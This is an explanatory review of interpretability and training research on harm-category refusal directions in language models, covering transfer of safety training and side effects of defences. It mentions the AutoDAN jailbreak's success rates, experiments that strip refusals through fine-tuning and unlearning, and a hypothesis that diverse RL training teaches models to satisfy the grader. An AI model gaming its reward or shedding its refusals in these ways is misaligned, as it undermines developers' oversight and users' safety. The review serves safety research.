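Although the directions differ, steering along any of them has a similar effect. Joad and colleagues steered three models on 100 prompts that called for a refusal and 100 harmless ones. As they increased the steering strength, the models refused more prompts of both kinds. This measures the conflict between safety and usefulness for each direction, not a conflict between two harms.

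At full strength the similarity is not very informative, because the model refuses nearly everything. Differences appear at moderate strength. The table shows the percentage of prompts that Gemma refused at two strengths:

| Direction added | Should refuse, strength 30 | Harmless, strength 30 | Harmless, strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 98 | 65 | 100 |
| Crimes | 98 | 66 | 100 |
| Inappropriate topics | 99 | 60 | 100 |
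| Unqualified advice | 98 | **82** | 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 | 38 | 88 |

At strength 30, all four harm directions produce about the same refusal rate on prompts that call for refusal, but the advice direction causes many more mistaken refusals. The exact numbers may be unreliable, because the unsteered model refuses 50% of the harmless prompts by design, yet the rate was only 20% to 29% at the weakest steering strength. It is hard to see why adding a refusal direction would lower it.

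The directions also affect how the model refuses. In Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made the model cite its limitations in every refusal, while the direction for incomplete requests mostly made it say the request was unclear. The harm directions mostly produced refusals on grounds of safety or ethics. They differed less from one another, though sometimes in odd ways. For example, a model steered along the advice direction refused a question about stealing from an old lady and added that it was not a lawyer.

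To explain why different directions have such similar effects, Joad and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers guess its meaning from the prompts that activate it most. For each kind of refusal, Joad and colleagues ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000.

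At layer 20, any two of the 11 lists shared at least 767 features. Each pair of the four SORRY-Bench lists shared 951 to 963, and each of the four shared about 850 with the list for incomplete requests. Joad and colleagues call the features common to all 11 lists a core. Outside the core, they found features specific to a style, such as a curt "I don't understand", or to a domain, such as legal disclaimers or harassment. Steering along the average of ten top-ranked features raised refusals much as the original directions did, while randomly chosen features had a far weaker effect.

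The size of the core is less certain than its existence. Joad and colleagues put it at 893 features for this layer, which can't be right, because some pairs of lists share fewer features than that. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports that only about 91 features are active at once in an autoencoder of this size at the same layer of the same model. Many of the 1,000 listed features may therefore barely distinguish refused from answered prompts, and the overlap among the most important ones could be smaller. A shared feature also doesn't always have the same meaning. A language model used to label the features described one as missing or external content when given all the data, but as malware and doxxing when given only crime prompts.

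In November 2026, Khindkar and Povarova compared Gemma's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from a developer. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.25. Adding the harmful-content direction to questions about the system prompt raised the rate of safety vocabulary from 2.55 to 10.37 matches per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16. The model still refused, but said that an answer could be harmful. Adding the system-prompt direction to harmful requests had a much weaker effect.

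Only one of these two kinds of refusal concerns a harm, and Khindkar and Povarova used just ten prompts per group to fit the directions. Part of the rise also comes from stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", which their word list counts. The result still suggests a kind of interference that wouldn't show up in refusal rates. If training on fraud pushed the wording of self-harm replies towards crime and danger, the replies would be worse for the people receiving them, but the number of refusals wouldn't change.

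### Fifty-five harms and nearly one direction

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, examined narrower kinds of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. For each of 55 kinds, they trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones. They then calculated how many dimensions the 55 probe directions occupy. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ are the singular values of the matrix of directions, from largest to smallest, the effective rank is the smallest $m$ for which

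$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_m^2 \;\ge\; 0.95\,(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2)$$

It is the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the directions' total squared length. This number was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last, so the 55 directions were almost parallel in those layers.

The small differences that remained did not follow the dataset's broader categories. Shah and colleagues clustered the directions and compared the clusters with those categories, using an index that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The index averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072. A policy's categories may therefore be a poor guide to which harms a model represents similarly.

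The near-perfect overlap is probably an overestimate. Each probe used only ten harmful prompts and a baseline of ten general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, with no matching by topic. In the earlier formula, $s$ could be very long simply because all the harmful questions differ from general instructions in the same ways. The probes were 90% accurate on held-out prompts of the same kind but averaged only 65% on other datasets. Some responded strongly to words such as "say" and "top".

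A single direction also doesn't contain everything the model represents about harm. When Shah and colleagues subtracted each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes on what was left, the new probes were still about 87% accurate. Steering along the dominant direction cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated method for finding prompts that get around refusals, from 94% to 50% in Llama. In Qwen2-7B, the attack succeeded every time with or without steering. So a shared direction can affect many harms at once, but the size of the effect depends on the model.

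### What each category adds to general harm

With matched prompts, Park and colleagues could ask what remains of a category's direction after they take out the general one. They computed a general harm direction $v_g$ from another 100 pairs spread across all 11 categories. The *category residual* is

$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g, \qquad \hat{v}_g = \frac{v_g}{\|v_g\|}$$

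The subtracted term is the part of $v_c$ that lies along the general harm direction $v_g$, so the residual is orthogonal to $v_g$ at that layer. If a model represented all harms identically, the residuals would contain only noise, and adding them to harmless prompts would have no systematic effect.

The residuals did have systematic effects. In all three models, those for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence did the most to make harmless prompts seem harmful. Residuals for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and those for malware, fraud, economic harm, political campaigning and financial advice had little or none. The weak residual for fraud suggests that the general direction already carries most of the harm signal and that the residual mainly encodes the topic, so the model may still recognise fraud as harmful.

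Park and colleagues then ranked the 11 categories by the size of these effects and compared the rankings between models. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order:

| Models compared | Judged harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.59 |

Across models, the residuals rank in much the same order for signaling harm, but less so for triggering refusal. With only 11 categories, a correlation of 0.59 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The adult-content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama. Within each model, the harm and refusal rankings were also similar, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. The main exception is the mismatch, described earlier, between the hate and illegal-activity residuals in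 Qwen.

The agreement on harmfulness could come from similar training text, and the disagreement on refusal from each developer's safety training. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation. It only partly fits the results of Zhao and colleagues, who found refusal directions to be the more consistent ones, but they compared categories within a model, whereas these correlations compare models.

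When Park and colleagues added a residual at a single layer, activations at later layers usually moved towards the general harm direction, and by more than when they added random directions. Two harms that look distinct at one layer can therefore still influence the same decision later.

### From geometry to training

The cosines between directions suggest hypotheses about training but don't test them. A shared core suggests that learning to refuse one harm should help a model refuse others. It also suggests a common threshold for refusal, so lowering it for one harm would make the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. In *Domain-Specificity of Refusal Representations in Large Language Models*, Tucker and Leon (2026) compared refusal directions across fields of knowledge and also concluded that one direction is universal and that damage to it would weaken safeguards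 everywhere.

But the same geometry can produce helpful or conflicting gradients, depending on what the policies require. Suppose training changes only a vector $w$ that turns an activation $x$ into a probability of refusal, $p = \sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Let the target $y$ be 1 if the model should refuse and 0 if it should not. With the standard loss for such a classifier, the gradient for one example is $(p - y)\,x$. For examples from categories $i$ and $j$, the dot product of the gradients is

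$$g_i \cdot g_j = (p_i - y_i)(p_j - y_j)(x_i \cdot x_j)$$

The last factor is the similarity of the two representations. The other two depend on the policies and on how much the model has already learned. Here is what happens when the similarity is 0.8:

| Policy for $i$ | Policy for $j$ | Current probability of refusal | $g_i \cdot g_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | 0.5 for both | +0.2 |
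| Refuse | Give a supportive reply | 0.5 for both | **−0.2** |
| Refuse | Refuse | 0.99 for both | +0.00008 |

Similar representations help when both policies call for refusal and cause conflict when one calls for something else. Fraud and weapons would be in the first row, while fraud and self-harm could be in the second. In the third row, the model has already learned to refuse both, so the gradients almost vanish even though the representations are just as similar as before. This is why we can learn so little about a model's training from the finished model. Real fine-tuning also changes the activations, so geometry and gradients are less closely related than in this example.

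Residuals make it possible to treat two harms differently, but they also make conflict possible. To refuse fraud but answer a person in distress, $w$ has to rely on whatever distinguishes the two kinds of request. If their representations were identical, no $w$ could satisfy both policies. Conflict can arise because an update that suits one category's residual may not suit another's, and the update's effects can spread to the general harm signal in later layers.

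Much of the geometry that different harms share may exist before any safety training, including refusal training. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) studied 12 models and could separate harmful from harmless requests with a single direction even in base models, which have had no training as assistants.

Later training can change how a model represents different harms. Khindkar and Povarova describe work by Alagharu and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned a model with a different refusal token for each category and obtained separable directions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model to accept unsafe requests in one area may weaken safety elsewhere because it acts on shared refusal signals instead of the more specific harm signals. They leave this to future work.

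*Harmfulness directions in Olmo* studies training more directly by tracking the directions for several harms, including violence, privacy and financial crime, across successive checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. This can show when the directions form and whether they move apart. However, the project uses Alpaca prompts as its harmless examples, so shared differences from those prompts could again make the harms look more alike. A direct test would also record each category's gradient at every checkpoint and check whether categories with similar directions have gradients that agree.

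## Does learning to refuse one harm carry over to others?

The shared core of refusal features suggests that training on one harm helps with others. A full transfer matrix would test this, but a limited literature search found none for refusal training. Several smaller experiments cover parts of the question, though most measure carry-over without the single-category baseline needed to detect interference.

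### Training on one harm and testing on six

Del Pinal and colleagues come closest to answering this question. They taught Mistral-7B, a base model without safety training, to follow instructions. It then gave harmful answers to 92% of 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. They trained copies of this model on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. Each copy's safety examples were either all about harassment, all about illegal acts, or a mix of many harms.

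A larger model produced the safe answers by criticising and rewriting unsafe ones according to a *constitution*, a written set of principles. Three of the four constitutions Del Pinal and colleagues used came from ethical theories (consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics), and the fourth described an assistant subordinate to humans. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over the four constitutions, with each narrow model's own category in bold.

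| Test category (number of prompts) | Before safety training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological (42) | 98 | 39 | 9 | 10 |
| Cybercrime (52) | 89 | 32 | 15 | 12 |
| Harassment (21) | 86 | **6** | 10 | 4 |
| General harm (18) | 96 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Illegal acts (53) | 93 | 16 | **10** | 7 |
| Misinformation (54) | 91 | 27 | 20 | 9 |

Training on a single harm cut the harmful response rate by more than half in every category. Overlap between the training and test topics can't explain all of this, because Del Pinal and colleagues removed harassment examples that involved weapons and checked that no illegal-acts examples involved misinformation. But they kept illegal-acts examples that involved weapons, so the 9% in the first row may partly come from direct training on weapons.

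The bold entries are relevant to interference. A mixed model sees far fewer examples of harassment or illegal acts than a model trained only on that category, so it should do worse on that category if training on other harms doesn't help or interferes. The mixed model gave fewer harmful responses in six of eight comparisons (two per constitution), tied in one, and gave slightly more in one. The differences are small, there were only 21 harassment prompts, and each model was apparently trained only once. Still, replacing most of a category's examples with examples of other harms did not noticeably worsen results on that category.

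This is a fairly easy case, because the right response to both harassment and illegal requests is usually to decline. The experiment has no category like self-harm, where a flat refusal may be wrong. HarmBench also contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Carry-over also depended on the answers used in training. After training on a few hundred answers to the same harassment prompts, the virtue-ethics model gave harmful responses to 9% of misinformation requests and the subordinate model to 52%. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning brings out a character, or *persona*, that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. To test this, they asked the models about abstract ethical statements. After harassment training, the deontological model took the deontological side 96% of the time and the consequentialist model took it 32%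 of the time, compared with 63% before safety training.

Even the mixed models handled HarmBench's copyright requests badly, probably because the training data had few good copyright examples, so Del Pinal and colleagues excluded these requests from the table. The averages therefore leave out a harm to which safety training apparently carried over poorly.

### Leaving categories out

Another way to test carry-over is to train on every category except one. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes such a test for probes, using the 14 BeaverTails categories. The test fits a probe on 13 categories in a Llama model, translates it into the activations of Falcon-Mamba, which has a different architecture, and applies it to the remaining category. The translated probe scored 1.00, where 0.5 is chance, and beat a scrambled translation in all 14 cases. A probe can therefore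 detect a kind of harm that was missing from its training data. However, the harmful and harmless prompts were very easy to separate, and the test did not involve training a model to refuse.

One result hints that carry-over can be negative. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports scores for SafeMoE, a system of specialised sub-networks, trained on four categories of harm: drugs and weapons, psychological harm, cybercrime and economic crime. Violence and physical harm were not among them. As the number of training examples per category rose from 20 to 50 to 100, one version's safety score for violence fell from 87.0 to 82.0 to 79.0, while its score for physical harm rose from 80.0 to 85.9 to 87.8.

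The fall could be interference, or it could come from a conflict between safety and usefulness. The informativeness score for answers about violence rose from 6.36 to 7.29, so the model may have become more willing to give details. This explanation is incomplete, because answers about physical harm also became more informative without becoming less safe. The change could also be noise.

### Why varied examples might carry over better

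A simple model shows why a mix of harms could teach a more general kind of refusal. Suppose again that a request in category $c$ has the representation $s + u_c$, with a shared part $s$ and equally long, mutually orthogonal specific parts $u_c$. A linear refusal score $w \cdot x$ starts at zero and trains on equal numbers of examples from $K$ categories. The first step moves $w$ in the direction

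$$s + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} u_c$$

The score for a category that was not in training, as a fraction of the score for one that was, is then

$$R(K) = \frac{\|s\|^2}{\|s\|^2 + \|u\|^2 / K}$$

If the shared part $s$ and the specific part $u$ are equally long, half the effect carries over to other categories after training on one category, and 89% after training on eight. The carryover increases because each specific part then appears in only a fraction of the examples, while the shared part appears in all of them. Relying on $s$ could also make the model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

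The model is too simple to explain everything. It predicts that a specialist will do better on its own category than a mixed model trained on the same total number of examples, but Del Pinal and colleagues mostly found the opposite. Perhaps a varied dataset also prepares a model for unusual requests within a category.

Training may also teach a general strategy that developers don't want. *Physics of RL*, a post about a toy model of reinforcement learning, proposes that more diverse training makes a model more likely to reason about how to get reward. In the toy model, this strategy can become dominant if training is diverse enough, even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This method could help show whether varied safety training teaches a model to avoid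 harm or just to satisfy the grader, though neither source is about harm categories.

### Small safety datasets

Direct tests of category balance have found only small benefits. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary examples plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples. They chose the safety examples at random, in equal numbers from each harm category, or in equal numbers using only refusals of harmful requests. They then rated the harmfulness of the models' answers to 700 BeaverTails prompts on a scale from 0 to 4. The model trained without safety examples scored 2.37.

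| Choice of safety examples | 50 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.16 | 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Balanced | 2.13 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Balanced, refusals only | 2.07 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Pham and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that diversity across categories is crucial. The uncertainty ranges for random and balanced selection overlap at every dataset size, and the number of examples matters far more than balance. The random samples also came from a varied pool of 2,483 examples, so they were already diverse. The experiment therefore compares two diverse mixes and can't show what happens when a dataset covers only one or two harms.

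*STAR-1*, released in April 2025, is a good example of how much a small, varied dataset can achieve. *STAR-1* collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, leaving 40,961 in eight categories. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was given the policy for each request's category and wrote its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o then graded the responses for safety, use of the relevant policy and quality of reasoning. Only 2,368 responses got full marks on all three.

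The last step cut these to 1,000 examples while preserving variety. Each example's priority for removal was $p_s \times p_c$, where $p_s$ is the share of examples from the same source and $p_c$ is the share in the same category, but it was set to zero if either share was below average. The creators repeatedly removed the example with the highest priority, which thinned out the most common combinations of source and category first.

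After fine-tuning, five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters increased their average share of safe responses across four safety benchmarks by 40 percentage points. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from 55.7% to 94.6%. These averages aren't broken down by harm category, so they can't show whether some categories gained less than others.

The ablations, which change one ingredient at a time, don't separate the effect of diversity from that of quality. The table compares the final dataset with a version that had lower GPT-4o grades and with SafeChain, an earlier dataset whose reasoning doesn't cite explicit policies. The figures are average percentages of safe responses.

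| Safety training data | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 45.4 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 random examples | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 examples | 71.3 | 70.6 |
| 1,000 examples with lower grades | 76.0 | 83.9 |
| Final 1,000 examples | 90.3 | 93.3 |

Using higher-graded examples clearly helped, while 39,000 more SafeChain examples added little. Removing the written reasoning lowered safety by an average of 18.5 points across three models. But none of the main ablations changes the number of categories. The simplest missing comparison is training on 1,000 examples chosen at random from the 2,368 top-graded ones, without the step that preserves variety. A stronger test would use equally good examples from only one or two categories.

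Training on the dataset made models safer but less useful. Two models trained on it responded appropriately to only 68.9% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Adding up to 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones raised this to 78.1%, but lowered the safety average from 94.0% to 90.3%.

### How far a loss of safety spreads

Carry-over can also be harmful, because a model that stops refusing in one domain may stop refusing in others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, removed refusals in one domain at a time and measured refusal rates in seven. These are the percentages for Mistral-7B:

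| Domain tested | Original model | Cybersecurity refusals removed | "Safety" refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | **6.0** | 10.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | **36.6** |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 |

Removing cybersecurity refusals mainly affected the safety domain, while removing safety refusals affected most domains and reduced cybersecurity refusals almost as much as targeting them directly. Qwen-7B showed a similar contrast, but that comparison is less fair because the researchers changed all the parameters for safety and only a small set of added weights for cybersecurity.

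Mushtaq and colleagues link the pattern to overlapping representations. In an early layer of the original Mistral model, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to the activations for safety prompts, while the safety direction was similar to the activations for all the other domains. Two interventions are too few to establish this link. The safety prompts also came from general benchmarks that may cover many kinds of harm, so the wide spread could reflect the range of harms in those prompts.

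Training on general harms can also weaken refusals in a specialised domain. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a code model separately on three harmful datasets of 300 examples each, two about code and one about general harms. The general dataset weakened refusals of harmful coding requests the most on all three benchmarks, and the model trained on it complied with more than 91% of requests on each. This shows that a developer can't tell from the topic of the training data alone which safeguards are at risk. It doesn't prove that general harms are worse for code safety, because the datasets may differ in more than their subject.

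### Why spreading isn't conflict

When a loss of safety spreads, the categories are coupled, meaning that a change to one also changes the other, but they needn't conflict. Harmful training on category $i$ moves the parameters roughly along $+g_i$, the opposite of a safety training step, so the first-order formula for the safety loss on $j$ changes sign:

$$\Delta L_j \approx +\eta \, g_i \cdot g_j$$

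If the damage spreads, this is positive, and so is the dot product. By the same formula, safety training on $i$ would then help $j$. If the objectives conflicted, the model would become safer on $j$ as it lost its safety on $i$. Mushtaq and colleagues saw almost no sign of this when they removed refusals from one domain, as no other domain's refusal rate rose by more than one percentage point.

This argument is only approximate. Removing refusals isn't the exact opposite of teaching them, and long training can damage a model in ways that the first-order formula misses. The measurements count only refusals, so they can't detect a conflict with a policy that requires another kind of response.

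Training can also separate the categories, at least partly. Mushtaq and colleagues repeated the training with added examples of refusals from the other domains. In the most successful case, fine-tuning Mistral to comply in the safety domain left its refusal rate there at 27.7%, while its refusal rate stayed at 96.0% for bias and rose to 99.0% for cybersecurity. A single model could therefore follow very different policies in different domains when its training data included examples of each. In the other cases, refusals recovered only partly.

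A few examples may be enough to preserve much of a model's safety. Tian and colleagues designed a defence that trains on eight trusted examples of refusals alongside a user's data and keeps the start of each response close to the original model's. It lowered the rate of harmful compliance by an average of 72 percentage points, and models trained with it refused only 2.7% of XSTest's safe prompts. The eight examples may not account for the whole effect, because the defence also constrains how responses begin.

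### Why some categories stay weak

Finished models handle some harms much better than others, which may seem odd if safety training carries over so well. In tests on the aiXamine platform, the average gap between a model's best and worst safety categories was 16.8 points. Interference could cause such gaps, but so could unequal training data. The training mix isn't public for most deployed models, so research models offer better evidence.

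Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, took three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose refusals had been removed and trained them on about 7,400 pairs of safe and unsafe responses. The standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the safe response relative to the unsafe one. Their alternative trains on the same data in three stages, from easy examples to hard ones. An example is easy if the model's answer before this training already resembles the safe response. The last two columns give the percentage of harmful responses on three benchmarks, pooled over the models.

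| Harm category | Share of training prompts (%) | Standard DPO | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Illegal activity | 26.1 | 21.6 | 2.6 |
| Physical harm | 12.2 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| Other or not clearly harmful | 10.6 | 51.8 | 32.1 |
| Privacy violation | 10.0 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| Economic harm | 3.4 | 32.6 | 8.2 |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5 | 36.2 | 4.5 |
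| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1 | 24.2 | 3.8 |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1 | 19.3 | 9.3 |
| Political campaigning | 1.7 | 43.5 | 15.0 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3 | 42.3 | 18.7 |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Under standard DPO, categories with less than 5% of the training prompts had a pooled harmful response rate of 29.7%, compared with 16.5% for the other categories. Unequal data would produce this pattern, but there are large exceptions. Child sexual abuse has the smallest share of training prompts and no harmful responses. Illegal activity and hate have nearly equal shares, yet the harmful response rate for illegal activity is three times as high. Across the 11 named categories, the rank correlation between training share and harmful response rate is only about −0.3, though it strengthens to about −0.8 when child sexual abuse is excluded.

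Unclear policies probably explain some of the remaining differences. Political campaigning and professional advice are often legitimate, so a model has to learn which requests to decline. The catch-all category has the worst score in the table despite having plenty of examples. By contrast, almost any request for child sexual abuse material is clearly unacceptable, so the model may recognise it with little category-specific training. Traces of the original models' safety training may also have survived the removal of refusals.

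Training in order from easy to hard cut the harmful response rate from 29.7% to 7.5% in the rare categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the common ones. Both rates fell by about three quarters, without a meaningful rise in refusals of safe XSTest prompts. So rare categories don't have to stay as weak as standard DPO left them, though their harmful response rate was still about 1.7 times that of the common ones. The improvement could have come from less interference or just from better use of the data.

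More training data doesn't always help. When Kumar and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B with standard DPO on a BeaverTails dataset about four times as large, the model gave harmful responses to 72.2% of the benchmark requests, compared with 22.2% after training on the smaller dataset. They suspect the larger dataset's labels are noisier.

Unequal data, noisy labels and unclear policies are therefore better supported than interference as causes of weak categories. The evidence against interference is incomplete because Kumar and colleagues always trained on all the categories together. Fraud would be a good category to train alone for comparison, since it had only about 185 training pairs and a harmful response rate of 36.2% under standard DPO.

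## Can reducing one risk increase another?

Training a model to refuse one kind of harmful request mostly seems to help with other kinds, but nearly all the evidence comes from harms where refusal is the right response. Chat models also have to avoid stereotypes and protect personal information, which often requires something other than refusal. Several groups have found that training a model for one of these goals can make it worse at another. They mostly measured conflicts among safety, fairness and privacy, so their results are only indirect evidence about conflicts between harm categories such as fraud and self-harm.

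### What general preference training changed

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested five kinds of behaviour before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between responses. They used three Pythia models and Llama-7B, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They first trained each model to copy preferred responses, then used either DPO or PPO. PPO rewards answers that a separate reward model scores highly. The changes below are relative to the starting scores and averaged over the four models and both methods.

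| Behaviour | What the test measured | Average change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Recognising wrong actions as wrong | 31% better | Both |
| Stereotypes | Agreeing with biased statements | 150% worse | Copying |
| Truthfulness | Choosing the true answer to a question | 25% worse | Copying |
| Privacy | Revealing details the user had asked it to protect | 12% worse | DPO or PPO |
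| Toxicity | Continuing a sentence offensively | Almost none | – |

This doesn't show one safety objective interfering with another. The training data were about 100,000 general comparisons from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, not safety examples sorted by category, so fairness and privacy had no separate objectives.

Li and colleagues suggest that the training made models more inclined to agree with users, which would explain why agreement with stereotypes rose from below 40% to above 80%. The same tendency could explain the improvement in ethics. Every action in that test was wrong, and the model had to answer whether it was against human morality, so a model that simply answered "yes" more often would score better on ethics while also appearing more prejudiced on the stereotype test.

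### Side effects in 32 models

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, studied training aimed at particular risks. Their method, CrossRiskEval, compares a model before and after a *defence*, meaning any change intended to reduce one risk, and measures what happens to the others. They first posted the work in October 2025 and have since revised it. It uses nine measures:

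- **Safety:** toxic language, compliance with requests to misuse the model, and refusals of harmless prompts.
- **Fairness:** failing to recognise stereotypes, agreeing with them, and answering biased questions.
- **Privacy:** departing from human judgements about privacy, answering requests for private data, and revealing real email addresses from the Enron email collection.

Since over-refusal counts as a safety risk here, some of the apparent conflicts between fairness and safety are really between fairness and usefulness.

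Meng and colleagues applied six defences to each of three chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, giving 18 defended models. They also tested 14 models that the developers of various defences had released. For each pair of models, they ran every test five times, using the same random seeds before and after the defence. If $d_s$ is the change in risk for seed $s$, the paired t-test uses

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d / \sqrt{5}}$$

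where $\bar d$ is the average change and $s_d$ is its standard deviation across seeds. With five pairs, a change is significant at the 5% level if $t$ is above about 2.78 or below −2.78. Even a small change can pass if it is consistent. For example, DPO significantly improved Llama-3.1-8B's recognition of stereotypes, although its error rate fell only from 59.0% to 57.2%.

After Meng and colleagues dropped comparisons in which both the starting risk and the change were tiny, 166 remained. Of these, 128 (77.1%) showed a significant side effect, 83 of them harmful and 45 helpful. In the 18 models they trained themselves, 42 side effects were harmful and 37 helpful, while in the released models 41 were harmful and 8 helpful. The conclusion that most side effects are harmful therefore rests mainly on the released models, which vary much more in their starting points and training.

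The table breaks down the significant side effects in the 18 models. Based on the published scores, at least two more comparisons should have been dropped under the exclusion rule, so the counts may be slightly off.

| Target of the defence | Effects on safety | Effects on fairness | Effects on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | – | 2 worse, 8 better | 7 worse, 9 better |
| Fairness | 8 worse, 6 better | – | **14 worse, 2 better** |
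| Privacy | 6 worse, 6 better | 5 worse, 6 better | – |

Fairness defences usually made privacy worse, while privacy defences helped fairness about as often as they hurt it. All four released fairness models also revealed more email addresses and agreed less with human judgements about privacy. But the fairness results cover only two methods, so the asymmetry may come from those methods rather than from fairness defences in general.

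The effect of reducing one risk on another depends on the method used. In Llama-3.2-1B, the privacy defence NPO raised compliance with misuse requests from 37.1% to 50.2%, while another, RMU, lowered it to 34.0%. The same defence can also have opposite effects on different models. DPO training for safety moved Llama-3.2-1B away from human judgements about privacy but moved the other two models slightly towards them.

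The five seeds affected only how each model sampled its answers. The t-tests therefore show that a particular trained model differs from its starting point, but not that training it again would have the same side effect. This is a serious gap because the results of Cao and colleagues varied so much between training seeds. False positives from running many tests are a smaller problem. If no defence had any side effects, 166 tests at the 5% level would produce about eight significant results, far fewer than the 128 found.

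Some of the automatic scores also look unreliable. According to the refusal classifier, Llama-2-7B, a base model without chat training, refused 31% of harmful requests and 80% of harmless ones. The classifier may have counted incoherent answers as refusals, which would cast doubt on the results for the two released models built on Llama-2-7B.

### Damage that direct questions missed

Some side effects appeared only under stronger tests. Meng and colleagues tested a released version of Mistral-7B trained with Safe Unlearning, a defence meant to stop a model from producing harmful answers. Neither this version nor the original answered any direct requests for private data. But when the prompts used wording such as "the email address of [name] is" and included real pairs of names and addresses as examples, the share of email addresses revealed rose from 33.8% with the original to 54.1% with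 the defended version. The defence presumably didn't teach the model new addresses, so it probably made the model more likely to repeat ones it had already memorised.

The fairness tests showed a similar gap. The model answered none of the biased questions before or after the defence, but its agreement with stereotyped statements rose from 19.1% to 48.8%. A developer who tested only direct questions would have seen no change in either risk.

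### Comparing defences with maths training

Any fine-tuning can weaken earlier safety training, so a side effect might be unrelated to the defence's purpose. To test this, Meng and colleagues chose four cases in which a defence had raised another risk, and fine-tuned the same starting models on maths problems instead. They matched the defence's learning rate, number of steps, batch size and broad type of parameter update. The last two columns show how much the other risk changed relative to its starting level.

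| Model and defence | Other risk | Defence | Maths training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO | Misuse | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias | Privacy judgement | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Unbias | Privacy judgement | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Task Vector | Misuse | +56.3% | +19.9% |

Maths training never reproduced all of the damage, though in two cases it caused about 30% as much. These controls make ordinary forgetting unlikely to explain the whole effect in these four cases. They don't show that the two goals themselves conflict, because the defences also use different training methods from the maths control. For example, NPO lowers the probability of unwanted answers, while the maths training raised the probability of correct ones.

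### Neurons that affect two risks in opposite ways

Meng and colleagues also looked for a mechanism by examining *neurons*, individual units in the feed-forward part of each layer, in seven cases. A defence had clearly raised another risk in four cases, raised it slightly in one, and lowered it in two.

They began by choosing a token that signals each risk, such as "Sure" in reply to a request for misuse. They scored each neuron's effect on the probability $P$ of that token with *integrated gradients*:

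$$A = \bar v \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar v)}{\partial v} \, d\alpha$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar v$ is its usual value on the prompt. The score adds up the neuron's effect as its activation rises from zero to that value. For each risk, they selected the highest-scoring 0.3% to 2.2% of neurons, then looked for neurons selected for both risks.

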